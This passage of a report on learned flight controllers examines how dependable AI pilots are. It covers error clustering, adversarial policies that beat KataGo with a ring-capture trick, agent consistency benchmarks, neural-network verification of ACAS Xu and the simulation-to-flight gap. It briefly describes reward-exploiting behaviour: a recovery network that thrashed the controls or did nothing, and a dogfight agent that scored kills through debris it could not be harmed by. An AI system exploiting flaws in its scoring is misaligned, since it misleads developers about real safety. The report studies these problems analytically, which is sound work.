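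Errors are rarely independent either. Suppose the controller still gets one decision in 1,000 wrong on average, but its errors come in runs of ten. Then about 95% of 500-decision missions have no errors at all, and the rest have many. This is better than independent errors if a single error is enough to lose the aircraft, but worse if the aircraft can survive one error and not ten in a row. Learned controllers are prone to such runs because an error can take the aircraft into a situation that was rare in training, where the next decision is more likely to be wrong.

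The 61% figure could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a real mission. An average success rate per decision doesn't show how often the controller recovers from errors or how those errors cluster, so engineers would have to measure both to find out.

### Opponents look for weaknesses

Unlike dangerous weather, an opponent can seek out the conditions that a controller handles worst. The most thorough evidence of what happens then comes from the board game Go, where programs have been far stronger than humans for years.

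In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second network, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, it lost 72% of the time.

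The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the adversary captures it. Human experts have learned to do the same. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he had struggled with whether to still call such programs superhuman. An AI pilot's long record of wins against strong opponents is likewise weak evidence of how it will do against a weak but unusual one.

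KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trap to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. How often those adversaries won depended partly on how many positions the defended program searched before each move.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new adversary |
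|---|---|---|
| Examples of the trap in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

New attacks beat every defence, and most were variations on the ring, but the defences did help. The adversary that won 81% of games against the program trained in nine rounds won 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the win rate of the attack on the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks to train against took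 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so they think a complete defence may be possible with faster ways of generating attacks.

More recent work on smaller games separates the effect of more training from that of a harder game. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents to exploit an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In a small three-player version, these opponents did well against an early copy of the agent and progressively worse against copies with more training. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker takes away some of a trained player's available actions. Within one family of simplified poker games, agents in larger games were more vulnerable to a well-chosen attack. A targeted attacker's advantage over random interference grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531.

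A learned controller is harder to attack in air combat than in Go, where the adversaries trained against an exact copy of their victim and could query its network as often as they liked. An enemy air force would normally have to capture an aircraft or steal the software to do that. But it may not need an exact copy. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer without any training against it, and human players have used the ring trick against many different programs. A trick that works against one aircraft will also work against every other aircraft with the same weights. The longer developers keep those weights frozen, the more time opponents have to study the controller.

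### Three different claims

People who say that capability comes at the expense of dependability may mean any of three things.

Harder missions leave more of a controller's behavior untested. Given the same amount of testing, developers know less about a controller that fights several aircraft than about one that avoids a single aircraft. This comparison is between different missions, so it doesn't show that making a controller better at a given mission makes it less dependable.

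Larger networks are harder to verify because current proof tools scale badly with network size. However, a larger network may fail less often than a smaller one and still be harder to prove safe. A harder mission also does not always require a larger network.

The remaining claim is that constraints cost performance. Let J(π) be the average score of policy π. Then

max J(π) over policies that obey the constraint ≤ max J(π) over all policies

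because the wider search includes every policy in the narrower one. An AI pilot that may never bank beyond 30 degrees cannot turn as tightly as one that may. Of the three, only this is a trade-off with the mission held fixed, and the cost may be small or even zero. If the best policy never banks beyond 30 degrees anyway, the limit costs nothing. Training also seldom finds the best possible policy, so a constraint can even help by ruling out behaviour that leads nowhere.

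KataGo became more dependable with only a small loss of strength. Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. They added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched ahead. The rule stopped the passing trick completely but did not stop the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no fundamental trade-off between average and worst-case play, since a perfect player would have no weaknesses to exploit. KataGo's weaknesses are therefore a failure of training and were not necessary for its strength.

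### What AI agents show about average and consistent performance

If capability and dependability improve together on a fixed task, the trade-off must come mainly from choosing harder missions. Flight data are too sparse to test this, but researchers have measured it in AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks).

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on the more structured customer service tasks and hardly at all on the open-ended research tasks.

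That contrast fits the idea that agents are less dependable on harder tasks, but other differences between the two sets could explain it. The research tasks come in three levels of difficulty, which allows a more direct comparison. As tasks got harder, some models became less consistent and others became more consistent. The agents' confidence predicted their success slightly less well, and their ability to cope with disturbances showed no clear pattern.

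The way Rabanser and colleagues score consistency may explain part of this. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score 0.36. But five failures also score 1, so a model can become more consistent on hard tasks by always failing them. This may also be part of why they found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They instead suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a problem. Recent models did, however, estimate their chances of success more accurately and break fewer rules.

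In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. A model's average score is its chance of answering a question correctly on a single try. Its consistent score is its chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The last column below shows what the consistent score would be if all 16 answers were independent and equally likely to be right.

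| Model | Average score | Consistent score | Consistent score if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Small differences in the average become large differences in consistency, as expected when errors accumulate. But every model was more consistent than it would have been if its errors were independent, because models tend to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. Among the 12 best models, however, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, and most families of variants with any failures had them on just one question. If AI pilots behave like this, repeating one test scenario many times will reveal little about scenarios that look almost the same.

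The results are also evidence against a trade-off on fixed tasks. The models ranked in almost the same order by consistency as by average score. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average score rose from 96.8% to 97.8% and the consistent score from 83.4% to 92.4%. These results are more encouraging than those of Rabanser and colleagues, though the questions here are much simpler and need no tools. The failure rates aren't typical of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

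People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The mission table at the start of this section ranks missions by human ideas of difficulty, so its order may be wrong for an AI pilot. Using a camera to avoid one aircraft could be harder for it than a dogfight in which it receives the opponent's exact position.

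These failure rates don't carry over to flight. An AI pilot's network is usually much smaller than a language model, does a narrower job and takes in mostly numbers. Variation between identical attempts also matters less for a network with frozen weights. But real flights never repeat exactly, so the results on close variants are more relevant.

Language models and Go programs also became more dependable when they had longer to work on each answer. More reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistent score from 35.3% to 67.6%, and more search protected KataGo. A controller that issues ten commands a second doesn't have time for this, although software that plans a route or chooses a target may have several seconds. Extra reasoning did little for perception, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's consistent score on visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

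How much consistency an AI pilot needs depends on whether someone can catch its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. A safety pilot can correct some of those failures during a test flight, but on a mission without contact, the aircraft has to survive them.

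## What can be proved about a neural network controller

Testing checks a controller one situation at a time, so a controller can pass a test and still fail in an almost identical situation. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the controller has a stated property for every input in a stated range. It has worked best in aircraft collision avoidance, where the networks are small and engineers can calculate the right answers beforehand.

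### The ACAS X table

Large commercial aircraft carry a system that tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table computed before the flight. A version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises turns.

The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. A state *s* combines quantities such as the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed. The designers set a reward *r*, which is very low for a near collision and slightly negative for an unnecessary alert. For each action *a* in each state, the computer then calculates a score:

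Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here P is the probability that the action leads to state s′, "max" picks the best action a′ in s′, and the sum covers every possible s′. The computer works backwards in time, so the scores for ten seconds before the closest approach are calculated from the scores for nine seconds before. In flight, the system looks up the current state and gives the advice with the highest score.

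The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center. The horizontal table still exceeds 2 GB after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

Neighbouring entries in the table usually give similar advice, so a small neural network can reproduce most of the table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) found that such networks did as well as the table in simulation. In an early ACAS Xu prototype, 45 networks totalling under 3 MB replaced the 2 GB table. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 hidden units and five inputs (a distance,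 two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

A network also gives advice for all the states between the table's entries, and some of that advice could be wrong. Developers had already tested the collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that these simulations could not rule out faulty advice, and tried instead to prove that the networks gave none.

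### How Reluplex works

Each hidden unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged (the unit is active) and replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is inactive). If we know which units are active, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input satisfies them and breaks a given rule.

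Take a network with one input, two hidden units and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. We can look for a counterexample in each of four cases. If only the first unit is active, y equals x, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, y equals −x, which is also at most 1. If both are active or both are inactive, x and y are both 0. No case contains a counterexample, so the rule holds.

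A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the exponential growth of the search to these either-or choices, since the rest of the network is easy to handle. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

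Reluplex, their program, avoids most of the cases in practice. It starts with a trial solution that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. It also tracks the range of values that each unit can receive. In the small example, if x is between 0.2 and 0.8, the first unit is always active and the second always inactive, so neither needs to be split. In the collision avoidance networks, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

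Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" has a good score | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, false on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved on all | 11 hours |
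| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

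Property 2 was a poor requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst after an earlier instruction to turn. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable. A failed proof can reveal a mistake in the requirement as well as in the network, and it gives engineers an exact input to examine.

These proofs have two limits. Each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, so none shows that two aircraft will miss each other. Reluplex also uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds its results. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep rounding errors small but acknowledge that the checks don't guarantee a correct proof.

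### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates every output that a set of inputs can produce, rather than searching for one bad input. The exact set of outputs soon becomes complicated, so most tools enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box or a zonotope (a box-like shape with slanted sides). If this shape contains no unsafe outputs, the controller is safe for all those inputs. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the shape can also include outputs that the controller never produces.

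The small network above shows how this happens. When x is between −1 and 1, each hidden unit gives a value between 0 and 1, so a box calculation puts y between 0 and 2. The calculation doesn't account for the two units never being large at once, so it can't prove that y is at most 1. If the input range is divided at zero, the calculation gives y at most 1 in each half, which completes the proof. This takes two calculations instead of one, and a network with many inputs may need its input range divided into a very large number of pieces.

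Reachability analysis can also follow a controller through time. The tool starts with a set of possible positions, works out all the advice the network could give and where the aircraft could go as a result, and repeats. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2019 study that used this method to prove that simplified versions of the ACAS X networks avoid collisions. But the extra space in each shape carries over into the next step, so proofs about long missions are harder than proofs about short encounters.

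The number of variables is an even bigger obstacle. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) explain in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that the computation needed to check every possible state grows exponentially with the number of variables. The same growth makes test coverage difficult. Their method runs while the system operates and checks only the states it could reach in the next few moments.

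### What the best tools can handle

Developers of verification tools have competed every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For the following year, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools and 3,618 problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on graphics processors and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck came second. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

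The ACAS Xu networks are still among the problems. Tools now get 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, some of which originally took days or never finished. Other problems involve much larger networks, but they ask for different kinds of proof:

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs that vary | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safety in every state within fixed bounds |
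| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about advice in broad regions |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 | Steering commands stay close to a simple formula |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Changing pixels in particular images doesn't change the answer |

The image classifier is about 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but a proof about it covers only one picture and slightly altered copies of it. The proofs that cover every state are for tiny networks with at most six variables. An AI pilot in a fight between several aircraft would need a proof that covers many variables over wide ranges.

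The taxiing problem has only four inputs because its designers replaced the camera with a second network, which generates the view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Any proof covers only the images this network can generate, and a real camera may record others.

The competition also gives direct evidence that a more accurate network can be harder to verify. Its organisers describe image classifiers that a researcher trained to be easier to verify. One classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of test images that small pixel changes would not alter the correct answer. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the tool could prove this for only 60.3%. More than twice as many of the wider version's checks reached the 1,000-second time limit. A second comparison showed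 a similar but smaller trade-off, while in a third the wider network was better on both measures. Accuracy was also lower when the guarantees covered larger changes, at only 57.2% for the network built to withstand pixel changes four times as large.

Verification tools can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some of its problems have known answers so that organisers can catch mistakes. Until 2026, its rules allowed for small rounding errors in a way that could let one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it both count as correct.

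### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues find all of a network's mistakes and store the corrections, so they don't have to prove that the network is right. They call the result a Safety Net. They train a network on the complete decision table, compare its advice with every entry, and put the entries it gets wrong into a smaller lookup table. In operation, the system checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if the current state isn't there. They don't hold back any data for testing, because the network's only job is to memorise the decision table.

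They built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. One advises turns, and the other, VerticalCAS, advises climbs and descents.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each | 3 layers of 100 units | 5 layers of 100 units |
| Entries in the full table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
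| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Together, the networks and lookup tables give the right advice for every entry. Both systems fit in 512 MB of memory. On a desktop processor they answered in less than 50 microseconds, and ACAS X needs only one answer a second. Larger networks didn't help much, and beyond about 100 units per layer or five layers, the results became less consistent or worse.

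The quality of the network affects only the size of the system, because the lookup table corrects a poor network as completely as a good one. The vertical networks get about 810,000 entries wrong, and storing those takes up more than 99% of the system's memory. This changes the usual trade-off, since developers make the system dependable by using more memory and don't have to make the network less capable. Christensen and colleagues argue that the method automatically meets several of the European regulator's objectives for machine learning.

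Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, which exaggerates the saving because their simplified systems have far fewer states. The horizontal one, for example, assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. A Safety Net also returns only the best advice, not the scores, so a plain table could do the same job with one byte per entry. That table would take up about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Compression should matter more for the real ACAS Xu, which they estimate would have about 1.2 billion states in each of its parts, but they have not built a Safety Net of that size.

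### Between the grid points

The table's entries form a grid, and real aircraft are nearly always between its points. A Safety Net rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and gives the advice for that point. This advice is guaranteed to match the table, but it may be wrong for the aircraft's actual position.

The horizontal grid has directions in steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 10,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of nearly 800 feet. The error has no effect if all the surrounding grid points have the same advice. But if the advice is "weak left" at one point and "weak right" at the next, the rounding determines which way the aircraft turns. The original tables reduce this problem by blending the scores of neighbouring points.

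A proof over continuous ranges also covers the positions between grid points. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net, from 2021, that divided the states into 304,000 boxes. Verification tools checked whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box, and the system stored the boxes where they couldn't confirm this. Its networks took up at least 122 MB, partly because the developers chose a larger design. The 2021 system also covered only one value of the time until closest approach and one speed for each aircraft. Christensen and colleagues cover all the values of that time in their tables but leave proofs between grid points to later work.

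### Why combat has no table to check against

A Safety Net needs a complete table of correct answers to identify which of the network's outputs to correct. No such table exists for a fight between several aircraft, which has far too many states. Calculating one would also require a probability for everything the opponent might do, which is hard to estimate if the opponent adapts. For a whole mission, people would have to agree on a value for every possible outcome.

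If developers could calculate a table of the best action in every state, a learned policy would be useful only for saving memory. They use reinforcement learning for combat because they can't calculate that table. A method that requires the table therefore can't be used for the tasks that most need learning.

Even a complete table can contain mistakes if the model it is based on is inaccurate. For example, if real pilots respond to advice more slowly than the model assumes, a Safety Net will reproduce the resulting mistakes exactly.

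Engineers can still prove individual rules without a table, as Katz and colleagues did. To prove that a policy never commands a bank of more than 30 degrees, engineers don't need to know which manoeuvre is best. If the network is small enough, they could rule out specific mistakes by an AI combat pilot this way. They could not prove that it would choose the right target or retreat at the right moment, because nobody can write those requirements as conditions on the network's inputs and outputs.

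### An interceptor that is easier to certify

Another approach is to restrict the learned part of a controller so that engineers can analyse the rest with established methods. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) measured how much capability this restriction might sacrifice. It simulated a missile that has to pass within 25 centimetres of a hypersonic target, and compared three flight controllers. The first was a conventional autopilot. The second was the same autopilot with a network that continuously adjusted its gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to errors. In the third, a network controlled the fins directly.

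Each figure in the table is the share of 5,000 simulated attempts that succeeded.

| Conditions | Conventional | Learned gains | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion or disturbances | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Evading target, mild disturbances | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| The same, but the target can turn twice as hard | 52% | 53% | 83% |
| Evading target, large errors in the aerodynamic model | 60% | 70% | 84% |
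| Target weaving once a second | 24% | 30% | 88% |

Gaudet argues that the version with learned gains could go through much the same certification process as current autopilots. Engineers would limit the gains to values for which standard analysis shows a sufficient margin of stability. He didn't test it with those limits, and they could lower its success rate further. The standard analysis also isn't a full proof, because it treats the missile's behaviour as linear. Gaudet acknowledges that even the conventional autopilot isn't provably stable in realistic hypersonic flight.

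Some of the difference between the two learned versions may come from their training. The fully learned controller was trained with aerodynamic errors of up to 40%, and the other with errors of up to 10%. But training is unlikely to explain all of the difference, which was also large when the errors were small.

The fully learned controller was also more dependable by the simulation's measures. With the largest aerodynamic errors, it exceeded the missile's structural load limit in 0.8% of attempts, compared with 3.2% for the version with learned gains. But it is harder to certify, so an authority that requires the established kind of evidence might have to choose the version with learned gains, which also misses more targets.

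### Using AI only to design the controller

In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) leave the neural network out of the final controller. A language model helps design a simple control law and a proof that it works, and the spacecraft would carry only the control law.

One of their tasks is docking. The spacecraft's state *z* consists of four numbers, its position and velocity in two directions. The control law multiplies these by a fixed set of eight numbers to get the thrust. The proof uses a second formula, V(z), which measures how far the spacecraft is from its goal, somewhat like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If V shrinks by at least a fixed factor ρ at each step, then after n steps

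V(zₙ) ≤ ρⁿ × V(z₀)

In a typical design by GPT-6 Astra, ρ is 0.772. After 38 one-second steps, V is therefore less than 1/18,000 of its starting value, which guarantees docking to within 2 centimetres.

The language model proposes numbers for both formulas, and a separate program checks them with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Only designs that pass can become the final result, so nobody has to trust the language model. The best designs also receive a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

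Checking designs during the search made a large difference. In one experiment without a language model, the search ranked designs only by their performance in simulation, and none of the 10,120 new designs passed the check. When the same search kept some places for designs that had passed, 515 out of 10,120 did. Jain and colleagues also tried to find new proofs for 9,399 controllers from the first search and succeeded with two. The others may still be safe, but this suggests that it is hard to add a proof to a controller designed without one. Developers usually train AI pilots first and try to verify them afterwards.

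Another task is pursuing a spacecraft that tries to get away. The proof covers every strategy the target could follow, as long as its thrust stays below a stated limit. No amount of testing could provide that guarantee, as the attacks on Go programs showed. The proof is possible because the motion follows linear equations with only four variables. The model also puts no limit on the pursuer's thrust.

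The language model contributed less than the checking did. GPT-6 Astra's designs guaranteed docking within a median of 38.5 steps, and a conventional optimisation program came close, at 40. On a third task, turning a spacecraft to the right attitude, a hand-tuned control law had a stronger guarantee than the median result of any search. Jain and colleagues compared ways of choosing the numbers in a simple control law and did not include a neural network controller, so they didn't measure how much performance the simple law gives up.

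The proofs also hold only for the equations of motion the researchers chose. When they replaced the approximate equations in the pursuit task with more accurate ones, the ranking of the best designs changed.

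## How learned pilots have performed outside simulation

Simulator results, like proofs, hold only for the equations their designers chose. The simulation-to-flight gap is the set of differences between the simulator a controller trained in and the real aircraft, its sensors and the surrounding air. Even a controller with millions of simulated hours encounters all of these differences on its first real flight.

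Learned controllers have beaten champion drone racers, flown fighter jets in practice combat and pointed a satellite. Only the drone races provide enough data on attempts and crashes to estimate a failure rate. The jet and satellite tests show only that learned control can work in the real world.

### How the gap arises

The simulator may get the forces on the aircraft wrong. If it overstates a racing drone's thrust by 5%, the real drone accelerates about 3.4 metres per second squared less in a 7 g turn than it did in training. After half a second, it is about 0.4 metres off its intended path (½ × 3.4 × 0.5²). The controller can detect and correct the error, but it learned how hard to correct from a simulator with the wrong thrust.

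Delay has a similar effect. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that their racing drone, Swift, has a reaction time of 40 milliseconds. A drone flying at 22 metres a second travels almost 90 centimetres in that time, so a controller trained without this delay would start every turn that much too late.

Real sensors are noisy and fail in ways that designers may not think to simulate. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology whose accelerometer could measure up to 16 g. Hard turns and vibration together exceeded that limit, so the software misjudged where the drone was and flew it into gates. The drone's camera cable also bent under high thrust and picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights.

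A simulator also contains the exact position of every object, and designers can pass those positions to the network. In flight, the network has to work from an estimate. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that their control network treats the estimated position as exact, so it cannot fly more cautiously when the estimate is poor.

The last cause is how the policy is scored in training. Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network at Turkish Aerospace to return a jet trainer to level flight from dangerous attitudes. At first they rewarded it only for getting level, and it moved the controls rapidly back and forth. They added a penalty for rapid movements, but when the penalty was too large, the network did nothing. Even with a suitable penalty, it often exposed the pilot to negative g, which pushes the body up against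 the straps. They found these faults because the simulator calculated g and they checked it. If a simulator leaves out a danger, a policy isn't penalized for running into it.

Training makes these problems worse because it rewards whatever scores best in the simulator. If the simulated wing produces slightly too much lift in tight turns, the pilot will tend to learn to rely on those turns.

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, show how several small differences add up, even on a very simple task. Their network controls only the throttle of a simulated F-16 and has to hold a set airspeed. They trained it once, without disturbances, and then ran it 20 times in each of four conditions:

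| Conditions | Required accuracy at the end of the run | Runs that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | Within 5% for 10 seconds | 100% |
| Slight sensor noise, slower throttle | Within 4% for 8 seconds | 100% |
| Limited throttle, more delay or noise | Within 3% for 6 seconds | 90% |
| Different aerodynamic model, strong noise and delay, change of target speed midway | Within 2% for 5 seconds | 60% |

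The requirement became stricter as the conditions got worse, so the disturbances account for only part of the drop.

### How developers narrow it

The most common remedy is to vary the simulator at random during training, which engineers call domain randomisation. Let ξ stand for all the uncertain numbers in the simulator, such as thrust, drag and motor delay, and let J(π, ξ) be the average score of policy π in a simulator with those numbers. Ordinary training maximises J(π, ξ₀), where ξ₀ is the designers' best estimate. Domain randomisation draws a new ξ for each simulated flight and maximises the average:

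max over π of E[J(π, ξ)]

When thrust varies between training flights, a policy that depends on one exact value scores badly on most of them, so training favours policies that work across the whole range. In the Delft drone's fastest flight, the measured forces differed from the simulator's best estimates by up to 30%, and occasionally more, but the drone stayed stable.

Randomising the simulator reduces performance somewhat, since a policy that has to work with both weak and strong motors can't get the most out of either. Too much variation can even defeat its purpose. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) attributes low success rates and poor transfer to new real-world settings in earlier work to excessive randomisation. Randomisation also covers only what the designers included, so varying the drag won't expose a policy to electrical interference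 if the simulator doesn't model it.

Another remedy is to measure the gap and add it to the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues first flew their drone around the track with a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that records its position accurately. They compared these records with the drone's own position estimates and the simulator's predictions. The errors in the position estimates were partly random, so the team modelled them as random variation. The errors in the predicted motion were largely repeatable, so the team looked up corrections from similar moments in the recorded flights. They added both kinds of correction to the simulator and trained the policy further. The corrections apply to one drone, one set of sensors and one track, so a new setting requires new measurements.

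Bahnam and colleagues ran each of their racing networks 100 times in the improved simulator, with randomisation, and compared the results with real flights. The simulator predicted finishing times well but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model errors in the vision system. It therefore predicted capability better than dependability, which weakens any reliability claim based on simulated hours.

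### The AlphaDogfight trials

The best-known victory of an AI pilot took place in simulation. In 2020, DARPA invited eight companies to build dogfighting agents for a series of knockout tournaments, which *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes as a feasibility study for its Air Combat Evolution programme. The winning agent then fought a human F-16 pilot in identical simulated aircraft and won all five fights, according to The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*.

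The simulator gave the agents the opponent's exact position, which no real sensor could do. It also left out what happens after a kill. The Diplomat's *Airborne AI* reports that the AI scored several of its kills with the gun at point-blank range, and that experienced observers thought the debris would probably have damaged a real aircraft, or worse. The agent had no reason to avoid flying through debris if it couldn't be hurt by it. The 5–0 score shows that the agent was very good at the simulated fight, but in a real one, some of those wins might have destroyed both aircraft.

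### The X-62A flights

DARPA and the US Air Force next put learned agents into the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later flew the 2026 intercepts. The first AI-controlled flights, in December 2022, totaled more than 17 hours against simulated opponents, according to The Defense Post's *US Air Force Tactical Fighter Flown by Artificial Intelligence for First Time*. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that flying the agents was critical for checking how the simulator differed from live flight.

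In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried offensive ones and finished with head-on passes. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

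According to Defense One (2024), two pilots stayed aboard the X-62A throughout and could switch off the AI. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, but gives no figure for the other flights. DARPA declined to say who won the dogfights.

The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. If the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 13% of such flights fail. But the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. Each update restarts the count of failure-free flights, and a single clean flight of one version would rule out only failure rates above 95% at the same confidence level. The Air Force Research Laboratory presents rapid change as a strength of the aircraft, because a team can update an agent with flight data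 and fly it again within hours.

Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Defense One that the purpose was to show a way to test AI agents safely in air combat. The flights did this, with pilots ready to take over, but they were not meant to measure reliability. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Fortune (2024) that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". By May 2024, Fortune counted about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight.

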